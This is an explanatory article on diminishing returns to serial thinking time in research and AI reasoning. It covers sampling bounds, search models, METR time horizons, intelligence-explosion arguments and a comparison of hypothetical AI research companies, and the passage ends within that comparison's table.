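# Diminishing returns to serial thinking time in research and reasoning

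## What serial thinking time is and how returns to it are measured

Serial thinking time is the length of one connected line of thought, where each step can use the results of earlier steps. Research on its returns examines how much more a person or an AI system achieves by thinking for longer, and when the gains start to shrink. For example, how much more would a good researcher solve with ten more years on a problem, or a language model with ten times more tokens (the pieces of words it reads and writes)?

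Economists who study research and psychologists who study skill have long worked on versions of the question of how much extra thinking time helps. It now also matters to AI developers, because they can buy thinking time for their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use and from training techniques applied after the main training run, and less from larger models alone. The answer also affects forecasts of how fast AI would advance once AI systems do most AI research, since such systems could think much faster than people.

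### Serial time, parallel effort and subjective time

Parallel effort means several thinkers working on a problem, or several attempts at it, at the same time. Some tasks can be completely divided this way and others hardly at all. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contrasts a thousand separate one-hour math problems with debugging a complex system. A thousand people could finish the math problems in an hour, but they couldn't divide up the debugging, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

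Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make the same contrast with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, where a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In the hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others. Their formal definition, from complexity theory, classes a problem as parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with limited width (gates working side by side) and depth (steps in sequence). The width may grow polynomially with the input size, but the depth only as a power of the logarithm of that size. All other problems are inherently serial. The definition concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

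Most research mixes the two kinds of work. Nate Soares, in *a note about differential technological development*, imagines a project of 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each. Adding staff can't shorten these chunks, so the project takes at least 25 years.

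Even when work can be split up, parallel teams can waste effort by making the same discovery, a problem peculiar to research. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

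Subjective time is thinking time as the thinker experiences it. A mind running ten times faster than a human gets ten subjective days per calendar day, and if Soares's 25-year chunks consisted only of thought, it would finish each in two and a half calendar years. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that are 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one. Their figure includes a factor of three for working around the clock, which leaves a factor of about 17 for everything else, including better coordination. Claims about speed advantages in this literature are therefore often about working time, and only partly about the pace of thought.

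### Constant, diminishing and logarithmic returns

Returns are constant when every unit of input adds the same output. They diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. Logarithmic returns are a case of diminishing returns in which each doubling of input adds the same amount of output. The table shows one invented example of each, with a square root representing milder diminishing returns.

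| Units of input | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, constant returns | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Output, diminishing returns (square root) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Output, logarithmic returns (5 per doubling) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

In the logarithmic row, the second unit adds 5, and the last eight units together add another 5. Increasing input tenfold, from 1 unit to 10, would raise output from 10 to 100 under constant returns, to about 32 under square-root returns, and to about 27 under logarithmic returns.

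The two lower rows nearly coincide up to four units, but at 1,024 units they stand at 320 and 60. Data from an experiment that covers only two or three doublings of thinking time can easily fit both curves, although they imply very different results for a mind with a thousand times more time. Returns could also have a ceiling. If each doubling closed half of the remaining distance to 20, sixteen units would yield 19.4, and no amount of thinking would yield more than 20. Logarithmic returns have no ceiling, but steady growth in output requires exponential growth in thinking time.

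### Three levels at which returns can diminish

Within one problem, a thinker tends to try the most promising ideas early and may spend later hours on weaker ones. Over a career, a person works on many problems, gains skill, ages and takes on other duties, so a curve of lifetime output reflects much more than the value of an extra hour of thought. Across a whole field, people use up the easy results and leave the hard ones to later researchers.

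The best-known evidence on fields comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with the growth it produced in various industries, products and firms. Its leading case is the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew as fast as the productivity of each one fell.

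Returns can fall at one of these levels without falling at another, because a thinker can move to a new problem. If a researcher's output on any single problem follows the logarithmic row of the table, sixteen years on one problem yield 30 units, while one year on each of sixteen problems yields 160, the same as under constant returns. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes a similar pattern in skill. In its model, skill and performance level off when the difficulty of the task stays the same, as for someone who plays cards against one unchanging computer opponent, and the player's sessions get shorter near the plateau. Sessions last longer when the task stays suitably harder than the player's present skill. Because the plateau depends on both the learner and the task, a harder task can end it.

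Moving on works only if other problems of similar worth are available, though, and a year is long enough to get something out of each. A problem built like the hard Sudoku may yield nothing until the whole chain of steps is complete. Spending one year on each of sixteen such problems would then produce nothing of value, and the researcher should have stayed with one of them.

The decline that Bloom and colleagues found also doesn't measure the returns to one person's thinking. When a field has 18 times more researchers and no more progress, the ideas may have become harder, or the researchers may be getting in each other's way and repeating each other's work. Trammell asks for experiments that separate these two causes, for instance by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. Even if the experiments succeeded, they would not show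 how much a single researcher gains from a longer line of thought.

### Thinking time in AI models

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A developer can use it to have the model produce many separate answers in parallel or write a longer chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the chain of thought with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then makes up a justification for each line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

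Chain of thought is the nearest thing a language model has to serial thinking time. Liu and colleagues explain that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, performs only a fixed number of sequential steps in a single pass. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a longer chain allows more steps that build on earlier ones. The number of tokens is an imperfect measure of serial thinking because chains can be repetitive or irrelevant, and some models overthink, reasoning past the point where it helps.

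For longer work, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is defined as the time a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve of success against task length for each agent and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

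### The yardstick problem

The same improvement can look flat or steep depending on the unit of output. In chess, a standard formula converts the gap between two players' ratings into the share of points the stronger one is expected to score. Suppose that each doubling of a program's thinking time adds 100 rating points, so that returns per doubling are constant when measured in rating. Against an opponent that starts out equal, the program's expected score rises over four doublings from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, and the gains shrink. Against an opponent that starts out 400 points stronger, it rises from 9% to 15%, 24%, 36% and 50%, and the gains grow.

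Test accuracy has the same defect, since it cannot exceed 100%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out what this does to long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, then it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it completes with success rate s therefore has a length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

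With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 90% gives a task length of about 7 steps, 99% gives 69, and 99.9% gives 693. The first accuracy gain is nine percentage points and the second is less than one, but each lets the model handle tasks about ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues add that employers often pay people by the hour, so task length may track economic value better than accuracy on short questions does.

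The formula is an illustration and makes poor forecasts, because it assumes that the chance of an error stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first word. But without room to reason before answering, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Part of the reason for the faster decline is that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

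Averages can also mislead because the average gain can rise while fewer tasks improve. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) expresses the average gain over a set of tasks as the share of tasks that improve multiplied by the average gain among those tasks. Suppose one increase in computation raises scores on 50 out of 100 tasks by 2 points each, and the next raises scores on only 10 tasks by 12 points each. The average gain rises from 1.0 to 1.2 points, even though the number of tasks that improve falls by four fifths.

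Time horizons avoid the ceiling at 100%, but they depend on several choices:

- **The success rate.** Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the horizon at 80% success at about a quarter of the horizon at 50%.
- **The people on the clock.** Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), note that their testers knew less about each task than an employee would, which lengthens the times, and were probably more skilled than the average engineer, which shortens them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for horizons to double moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.
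- **The spacing of the scale.** Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is consequently much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

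The trend in horizons is therefore more reliable than any single value, and the highest values are the least reliable. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update from November by METR researchers, adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

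Estimates of a whole field's productivity also depend on how output is measured. Bloom and colleagues measured research output by the growth that followed from it and found a steep fall in productivity. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents and found that the average number per unit of research input is rising. In their data, firms' growth has declined after controlling for growth in patents. A patent count can rise because firms file more readily, and growth can slow for reasons unrelated to research, so neither measure settles whether thinking has become less productive.

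### Three views of what longer thinking would buy

One view is that returns to pure thinking diminish quickly and are logarithmic at best, and that a thinker who has spent long enough on a question gains more from new data than from further thought. A second view, which Greenblatt and Lifland support for AI research, is that fast serial thinking would compress decades of research into a few years. A third view is that experiments and coordination determine the pace of research, however fast the thinking is. Trammell supplies much of the reasoning for this third view, but he concludes only that such limits could delay an explosion in AI progress and that hardly anyone has measured them.

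The three differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether longer thought on a fixed problem keeps producing gains after the first hours or weeks, and whether the answer differs between people and models. The second is whether many short attempts can replace one long one. If they can, many slow thinkers would do about as well as a few fast ones, and the case for serial speed would be much weaker. The third is how many problems of similar worth are open to a thinker who has exhausted the current one. If there are plenty, saturation on single problems would slow a fast mind much less. The fourth is what share of a research project is spent waiting for training runs, laboratory results or other people, which faster thought does not shorten.

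## The view that pure thinking runs out quickly

Someone planning without any new information will usually do better with a day than with an hour, but it is much less clear that a century would be better than a year. In *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning?*, Oliver Sourbut (2025) describes the intuition that a plan made in a second may be weak, five minutes gives a somewhat reasonable one, a day gives a better one, and a year of full-time thought is already far into diminishing returns. Sourbut presumes that a century of isolated thought would be barely better than the year, and that more data would usually help more.

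The post leaves open when, if ever, extra reasoning gives more than logarithmic returns, and it sketches several simple models in which returns are at most logarithmic. Together these models are the best case for the view that pure thinking runs out quickly, but each depends on assumptions about how thinking works.

### Keeping the best of many proposals

The simplest model treats thinking as sampling. A thinker comes up with n proposals, judges the quality of each one correctly and keeps the best. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Let X stand for the quality of a single proposal, M for the quality of the best one, and E[ ] for an average. An upper limit on E[M] follows in four steps, for any positive number t:

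1. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). Hence exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)].
2. The best proposal is one of the n, and exponentials are always positive, so exp(t·M) is at most the sum of exp(t·X) over all n proposals. Hence E[exp(t·M)] ≤ n·E[exp(t·X)].
3. For a normal distribution, E[exp(t·X)] equals exp(σ²t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ ln(n)/t + σ²t/2.
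4. This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives

E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

Doubling this limit requires raising the number of proposals, n, to the fourth power, for instance from 10 to 10,000. The true averages are lower than the limit. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the table's averages for 10 and 100 proposals, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives those for 10,000 and above. The average for 1,000 follows from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

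| Number of proposals | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the best, in standard deviations | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 6.09 |
| Upper limit, √(2 ln n) | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 | 4.29 | 5.26 | 6.44 |

Going from 10 proposals to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, the next tenfold increase adds 0.73, and the one after that 0.61.

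At one proposal a minute, the best idea from an hour's work is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.02 for an eight-hour day, 4.43 for a working year of 2,000 hours, and 5.33 for a century of such years. The gain from a year to a century (0.90) is larger than the gain from an hour to a day (0.70), because a century is a hundred times as long as a year, while a day is only eight times as long as an hour. This conflicts with the intuition that a day clearly beats an hour but a century barely beats a year. If that intuition is right, returns must diminish faster than sampling predicts, or each further standard deviation must be worth less than the one before.

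The first two steps of the derivation work for other distributions too. The average of exp(t·X), seen as a function of t, is called the moment-generating function, m(t). Whenever it is finite for some positive t,

E[M] ≤ (ln n + ln m(t)) / t.

With t held fixed, only ln n grows, so the quality of the best proposal grows at most logarithmically. It grows at that rate when quality follows an exponential distribution. If the distribution's mean is 1, the best of 10 proposals averages 2.93, and each further tenfold increase in the number of proposals adds about 2.3.

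Neither derivation requires the proposals to be independent. A thinker who remembers every earlier idea and avoids repeating it faces the same limit, as long as each new proposal comes from the same distribution as the first. The thinker can escape this limit only if later proposals come from a better distribution.

### When the best ideas are far better than the rest

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) models economic growth as a search among ideas and proves that, for almost any distribution, the chance that a new draw beats the best of K earlier independent draws is about 1/K. The expected number of records, or draws that beat all earlier ones, in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This is about 10 for 10,000 proposals and about 17 for the 12 million that fit into a century at one a minute.

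Records thus become rare whatever the distribution, but how much each one beats the last depends on the distribution's upper tail. With a normal distribution, the margin tends to shrink with each new record. With an exponential distribution, it stays the same on average. With a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding a large value x is x^(−β), the margin grows in proportion to the record, and Jones shows that the best of n draws grows as n^(1/β). If β is 2, a hundred times as many proposals give a best idea ten times as good. The logarithmic limit doesn't apply to the Pareto distribution because its moment-generating function is infinite for every positive t.

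Jones uses growth models to test whether the value of research ideas has a Pareto tail or a thin one. With a Pareto tail, each valuable idea would raise productivity by a sizeable percentage, and a constant flow of them would keep an economy growing at a constant rate. With a thin tail, each idea adds little, so the flow has to increase to sustain that rate. The numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours the thin tail. This evidence is indirect, since patent counts also reflect filing habits, and the value of ideas may be distributed differently across a whole economy than among one thinker's proposals for one problem.

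Wang and colleagues provide data closer to the sampling model. They ran about 100 copies of an AI agent separately on each of 12 long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and completing formal proofs, and scored the results automatically. The best of 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement achieved by the best of 100. On 9 of the 12 tasks, a normal curve fitted to the scores gave an expected best of 100 that was higher than any agent's actual score. Failed runs had widened the fitted curve, and on one chip task the good runs clustered just below a ceiling. The upper tails were, if anything, thinner than a normal curve's, though some tasks had a maximum score, which rules out a heavy tail.

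Even with a heavy tail, the thinker has to recognise the best idea. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse what happens when an imperfect judge scores right and wrong answers and picks the highest score. Suppose right answers score higher on average, by a gap D, but the scores of wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, by an amount S. With few answers the gap in averages decides, and more answers help. With many answers the wider spread decides, and the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer. The changeover comes at roughly

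n* = exp(D² / 2S²).

If D is 1, that is about 7 answers when S is 0.5 and about 3,000 when S is 0.25. A person who thinks up ideas for years without testing any has a similar problem, since the idea that looks best may be the one they have overrated the most. Heavy-tailed quality helps only if errors of judgement have a thinner tail than quality does.

### Trees and combinations

Planning several steps ahead means searching a tree of options. With b options at each step, there are b^d plans of d steps, so a search through E plans reaches a depth of ln(E)/ln(b). With ten options per step, searching a million plans looks six steps ahead, and searching a billion looks nine. If each further step of foresight is worth the same, the value of search grows with the logarithm of the number of plans searched.

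Good judgement about which options to ignore improves this considerably. If only three of the ten options at each step are worth considering, a million plans are enough to look between 12 and 13 steps ahead, and a billion are enough for almost 19. Depth then grows about twice as fast, but still logarithmically. According to Sourbut, doing better than logarithmic growth requires either gains that dependably increase with depth or a search that grows less than exponentially.

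The search stops growing exponentially when the thinker can confirm each step before taking the next. A chain of 20 steps with ten options each then needs at most 200 checks, but it may need 10^20 if the thinker can only check the complete chain. Mathematicians do something similar when they prove a lemma, an intermediate result that later arguments can use. Nobody has to search that part of the tree again, and the lemma may shorten the proofs of other theorems. The tree argument is therefore strongest for problems where the thinker can't tell whether they are making progress until the end.

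Searching through combinations of ideas also gives logarithmic returns. Jones imagines recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, so 20 ingredients allow about a million recipes and 30 allow about a billion. If a good recipe's value is proportional to its number of ingredients, a thousand times more effort adds only as much value as ten more ingredients. Jones also shows that when the quality of recipes has an exponential tail, the best of all 2^N grows in proportion to N, and so to the logarithm of the number of recipes. Productivity still grows exponentially in his model, but only because the number of researchers grows exponentially, and N grows with it. A lone thinker who tries recipes at a steady pace gets logarithmic returns.

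This assumes that the thinker evaluates the recipes one by one. Jones recounts that the economist George Akerlof wondered whether most combinations might be like chicken ice cream, but a thinker can reject chicken ice cream without tasting it. A rule against combining two particular ingredients eliminates a quarter of all recipes, and ten such rules with no ingredients in common leave less than 6% of them. A thinker who learns general rules from a few failures therefore has far fewer recipes left to consider than one who rules out only the recipes that failed.

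### Lines of inquiry that lose their promise

In another of Sourbut's models, a century of thinking does achieve barely more than a year. A thinker has several lines of inquiry, starts with the most promising one and works down the list. Suppose that each line takes equally long and contributes 80% as much as the one before. After k lines, the total is 5 × (1 − 0.8^k) times the contribution of the first. Ten lines give 4.46, twenty give 4.94, and the total never exceeds 5. Sourbut notes that these returns are worse than logarithmic, although the two look alike over a substantial range of effort.

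He also admits that the model largely assumes its conclusion, and small changes to it show this. If the k-th line contributes 1/k as much as the first, the total grows logarithmically without limit, reaching 2.9 times the first line's contribution after ten lines and 7.5 times after a thousand. If it contributes 1/√k as much, the total after a thousand lines is about 62 times the first line's contribution. Sourbut supports the model's steeper decline only by observing that promise often seems to range over many orders of magnitude and that people take the easiest gains first.

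There is somewhat more evidence about whole fields. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts logarithmic returns in areas with many unrelated, one-off problems, such as research, lobbying and industrial innovation, and supports the prediction with data on drug approvals, experience curves and past research progress. Logarithmic returns would follow if the difficulty of problems were spread evenly across orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase in effort solved the same number of further problems. Progress in such a field has no ceiling, and the same would be true for a thinker who is free to change problems.

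The bounded total also depends on a fixed list of lines of inquiry. In practice, finishing one line often suggests new ones or makes an old one look better. Returns decline partly because the thinker picks the most promising lines first. A thinker who couldn't tell promising lines from hopeless ones would take them in random order and, on average, get constant returns until the list ran out.

### Chaotic systems

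In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so each further step of a forecast needs much better data. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates this growth for a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius R of 2 cm and are at least L = 5 cm apart. When the ball hits a curved edge, a small error in its position causes an error in its direction, which moves it further off course on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, or 5. An initial error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, by which time the ball may miss the disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces to the forecast.

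Strictly speaking, this is a limit on data. Sourbut concedes that precise data and extra computation are not quite the same thing, though they seem close. The difference makes the argument stronger for forecasts, because thinking cannot make a measurement more precise. Once the thinker has worked out everything the data allow, further thought does not improve the forecast. Ganguly (2025) states more generally that an observer with limited precision can predict a deterministic system with exponentially growing errors only up to a finite horizon.

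Planning doesn't always require a forecast, though. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and shoot it up ramps where its path is predictable. A reader replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong objected that Heninger had derived a limit on skill from an idealised table with no player. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, another LessWrong post, adds that a good planner would look for plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. Longer thought may well find such plans. The chaos argument is also weak in mathematics, where the thinker has the complete problem from the start and doesn't need to measure anything.

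When a plan depends on missing facts, someone has to observe them. Sourbut's companion essay, *You can't skip exploration*, argues that even the best reasoner would need experiments to make discoveries, unless it had a perfect simulation.

### What changes when each thought builds on the last

Sourbut points out that parallel thinking can't do better than serial thinking with the same total computation, because a serial thinker can always produce n separate proposals one after another and keep the best. A good serial thinker should therefore do at least as well as the sampling result, and the limit of σ√(2 ln n) no longer holds once the thinker starts to improve earlier proposals.

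A simple model of refinement gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The thinker makes ten variants of the current idea, moves to the best one and repeats. In the first round, the variants differ in quality from the original by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the best of the ten is better by 1.54σ on average. The result after many rounds depends on how quickly the standard deviation shrinks as the idea improves.

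| Average quality reached, in units of σ | 1,000 proposals | 100,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate proposals, keeping the best | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Refinement, spread stays the same | 154 | 15,388 |
| Refinement, spread in round k is 1/k of the first | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Refinement, spread shrinks by 10% each round | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Refinement beats sampling in all three cases, but the returns are constant in the first, logarithmic in the second and bounded in the third. The model also overstates the gains from refinement, because most changes to a good idea make it worse. If the average variant were 1.54σ worse than its parent, the best of ten would on average only match the parent, and the thinker would advance only in lucky rounds. So serial thought doesn't draw from a fixed distribution, but this alone doesn't determine the shape of its returns. Measured curves for AI models don't easily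 settle the matter either, because reasoning and brute-force search can look the same on a logarithmic chart, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains.

Wang and colleagues found that building on earlier work can beat making many separate attempts. They let teams of ten agents share their successes and failures on a forum. On one of the graphics-chip coding tasks, the average team scored 13.1, while the best of 100 separate agents scored 11.8. The average team beat the expected best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks. It lost on a task where almost every attempt failed, which left the agents little to share.

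The same researchers also tested longer work by a single agent, on the task of training a model to classify the points of a network. The agent could refine its work throughout the second six hours of a twelve-hour run, but its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Starting a second six-hour run and keeping the better result would have used the same total agent time and averaged 57.6. This was one model on one task, and the six-hour scores come from halfway through twelve-hour runs, so an agent with a six-hour deadline might have paced itself differently.

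## The view that fast serial thinking would compress decades of research

People who expect a lot from longer thought often imagine a mind much like a human one, only faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a mind a "speed superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain) on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his estimates that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

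These figures only convert calendar time into subjective time. An eight-hour day at a million times human speed contains about 900 subjective years, even if the last 800 produce nothing. The case for speed therefore also depends on what long stretches of thought achieve.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argues that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group at almost anything, because it doesn't have to split up the task, loses less time to communication and finishes any single item sooner. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching together would be only a bit faster than one. Groups have more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Speed matters most for work that can't be split up, such as the 25-year chunks Soares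 describes in AI alignment.

### Yudkowsky's argument from reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what happens when an AI spends its thinking on improving itself. Better algorithms or more hardware let it do more cognitive work, which it can put into the next improvement. He illustrates the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without that delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

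Suppose that each improvement to an AI makes possible another one k times as large. How fast the improvements add up then depends on both k and the length of each round, which faster thought shortens. If k is 0.8, the total never exceeds five times the first improvement, however short the rounds are. If k is 1.1, fifty rounds add up to 1,164 times the first improvement. That takes 50 years at one round a year, but an AI that works 50 times faster needs only one year.

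Yudkowsky calls the pessimistic case an "intelligence fizzle". If w units of work yield log(w) units of improvement, reinvesting the improvement yields log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement without reinvestment and 6.915 with it.

His main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. If minds had become exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the rough dates he uses, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one 1.8 million. The human brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, so he argues that if extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, leaving more energy for other organs. Instead, they grew to about four times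 the size of a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that selection pressure for intelligence may have grown over time, in which case returns could have fallen even though the pace stayed steady. He replies that returns can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only a 2s chance of spreading through the population, so evolution would have stalled if each improvement had helped much less than the one before. Another objection is that humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which lets knowledge accumulate and which a species can acquire only once. Yudkowsky accepts that there are one-time gains like this but doubts that all of them lie in the past.

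The evolutionary record is much stronger evidence about the returns to redesigning a mind than about what an unchanged mind gains by thinking for longer. Natural selection also tested every design in the real world, so each generation supplied new data that a mind doesn't get from thinking alone.

### Faster brains

Yudkowsky's argument about speed starts from the idea that time, as an economic resource, is the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane and the internal combustion engine simultaneously, for example. Because neurons fire only about 100 times per second, anything a person does in one second takes at most about 100 sequential steps. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about 10^14 sequential operations in a day. People talking without a break for 150,000 years, at one utterance every five seconds, would produce only about 10^12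 utterances. But a processor operation is far simpler than an utterance, so we can't infer from this comparison how fast an AI would think.

He also argues that thought is the scarce resource in most research, because most laboratories close at night so people can sleep. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their equipment's time. This is good evidence that most laboratories could handle a modest speedup with the equipment they have, since one that uses its equipment for eight hours a day could use it three times as much. But if researchers worked 50 times faster and needed equipment in proportion, the laboratory would have to buy more of it.

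Yudkowsky's broadest observation is that an extra decade seems to help science much more than extra scientists do. He sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists grew vastly. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" that chose its moves by majority vote, typically with about 5,000 voters. In a later note he concedes that Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example considerably. The observation about decades is also ambiguous, because a decade brings new instruments and discoveries from other fields as well as ten years of thought.

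Yudkowsky himself doubts that hardware speed would be a key factor throughout an intelligence explosion. He expects better algorithms to matter more and writes that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

### Why diminishing returns need not cancel the gain

A common reply to pessimists about long thought is that faster minds would still speed up research. Each decade of work in a field may yield less than the last, but a field running 50 times faster completes five decades of work in a year. If F(t) is what the field achieves in t years at human speed, the faster field achieves F(50t) in the same time. As long as F keeps rising, the faster field reaches every milestone in a fiftieth of the time, however steeply returns diminish.

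How much the fast field gains in any particular year depends on the shape of F. Suppose the first decade yields 100 units and each later decade yields 80% as much as the one before. The fast field gains 336 units in its first year, compared with 11 for a normal field. It gains 110 in its second year, 36 in its third and only 4 in its fifth, when a normal field would still be gaining about 10. Neither field can ever exceed 500 units in total, and the fast field approaches that limit much sooner.

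If returns are logarithmic, the advantage of speed depends on how much research people have already done. The table measures progress in doublings of total research time.

| Research already done | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings in the next year at human speed | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Doublings in the next year at 50 times human speed | 5.67 | 2.58 | 0.58 |
| Advantage of the fast field | 5.7 times | 19 times | 41 times |

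The advantage is greatest in the oldest field. A century of work has already been done there, so 50 more years increase the total by only half, and returns fall little over that period. But progress in that field is also slow, and even at 50 times human speed, a year's work would not double the total.

The argument assumes that faster thinking would reproduce decades of research, but those decades involved much more than thought. Bloom and colleagues found, for example, that steady progress in computer chips took more and more researchers, so a fast team of constant size would need more subjective decades than the field historically took. Later steps can also require harder physical work, which fast thinking can help plan but cannot carry out. A researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes this in a comment on *Superintelligence 5*. The first experiments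 needed a sheet, a base and a few wires. Later ones needed two sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, and researchers had to destroy the base while keeping every surface smooth.

On the other hand, people spend little of any decade thinking about a given problem. Yudkowsky guesses that about 20 days of sequential thought separated his views in 2013 from those in 1997. If research is similar, a fast mind might shorten decades of research by much more than its speed advantage, provided it didn't also need the experiences that filled the other days.

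### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the gain from speed in AI research by first asking how much a company would lose if it had less time. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100-years. An H100-year is the work that one H100, a type of AI chip, does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
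| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
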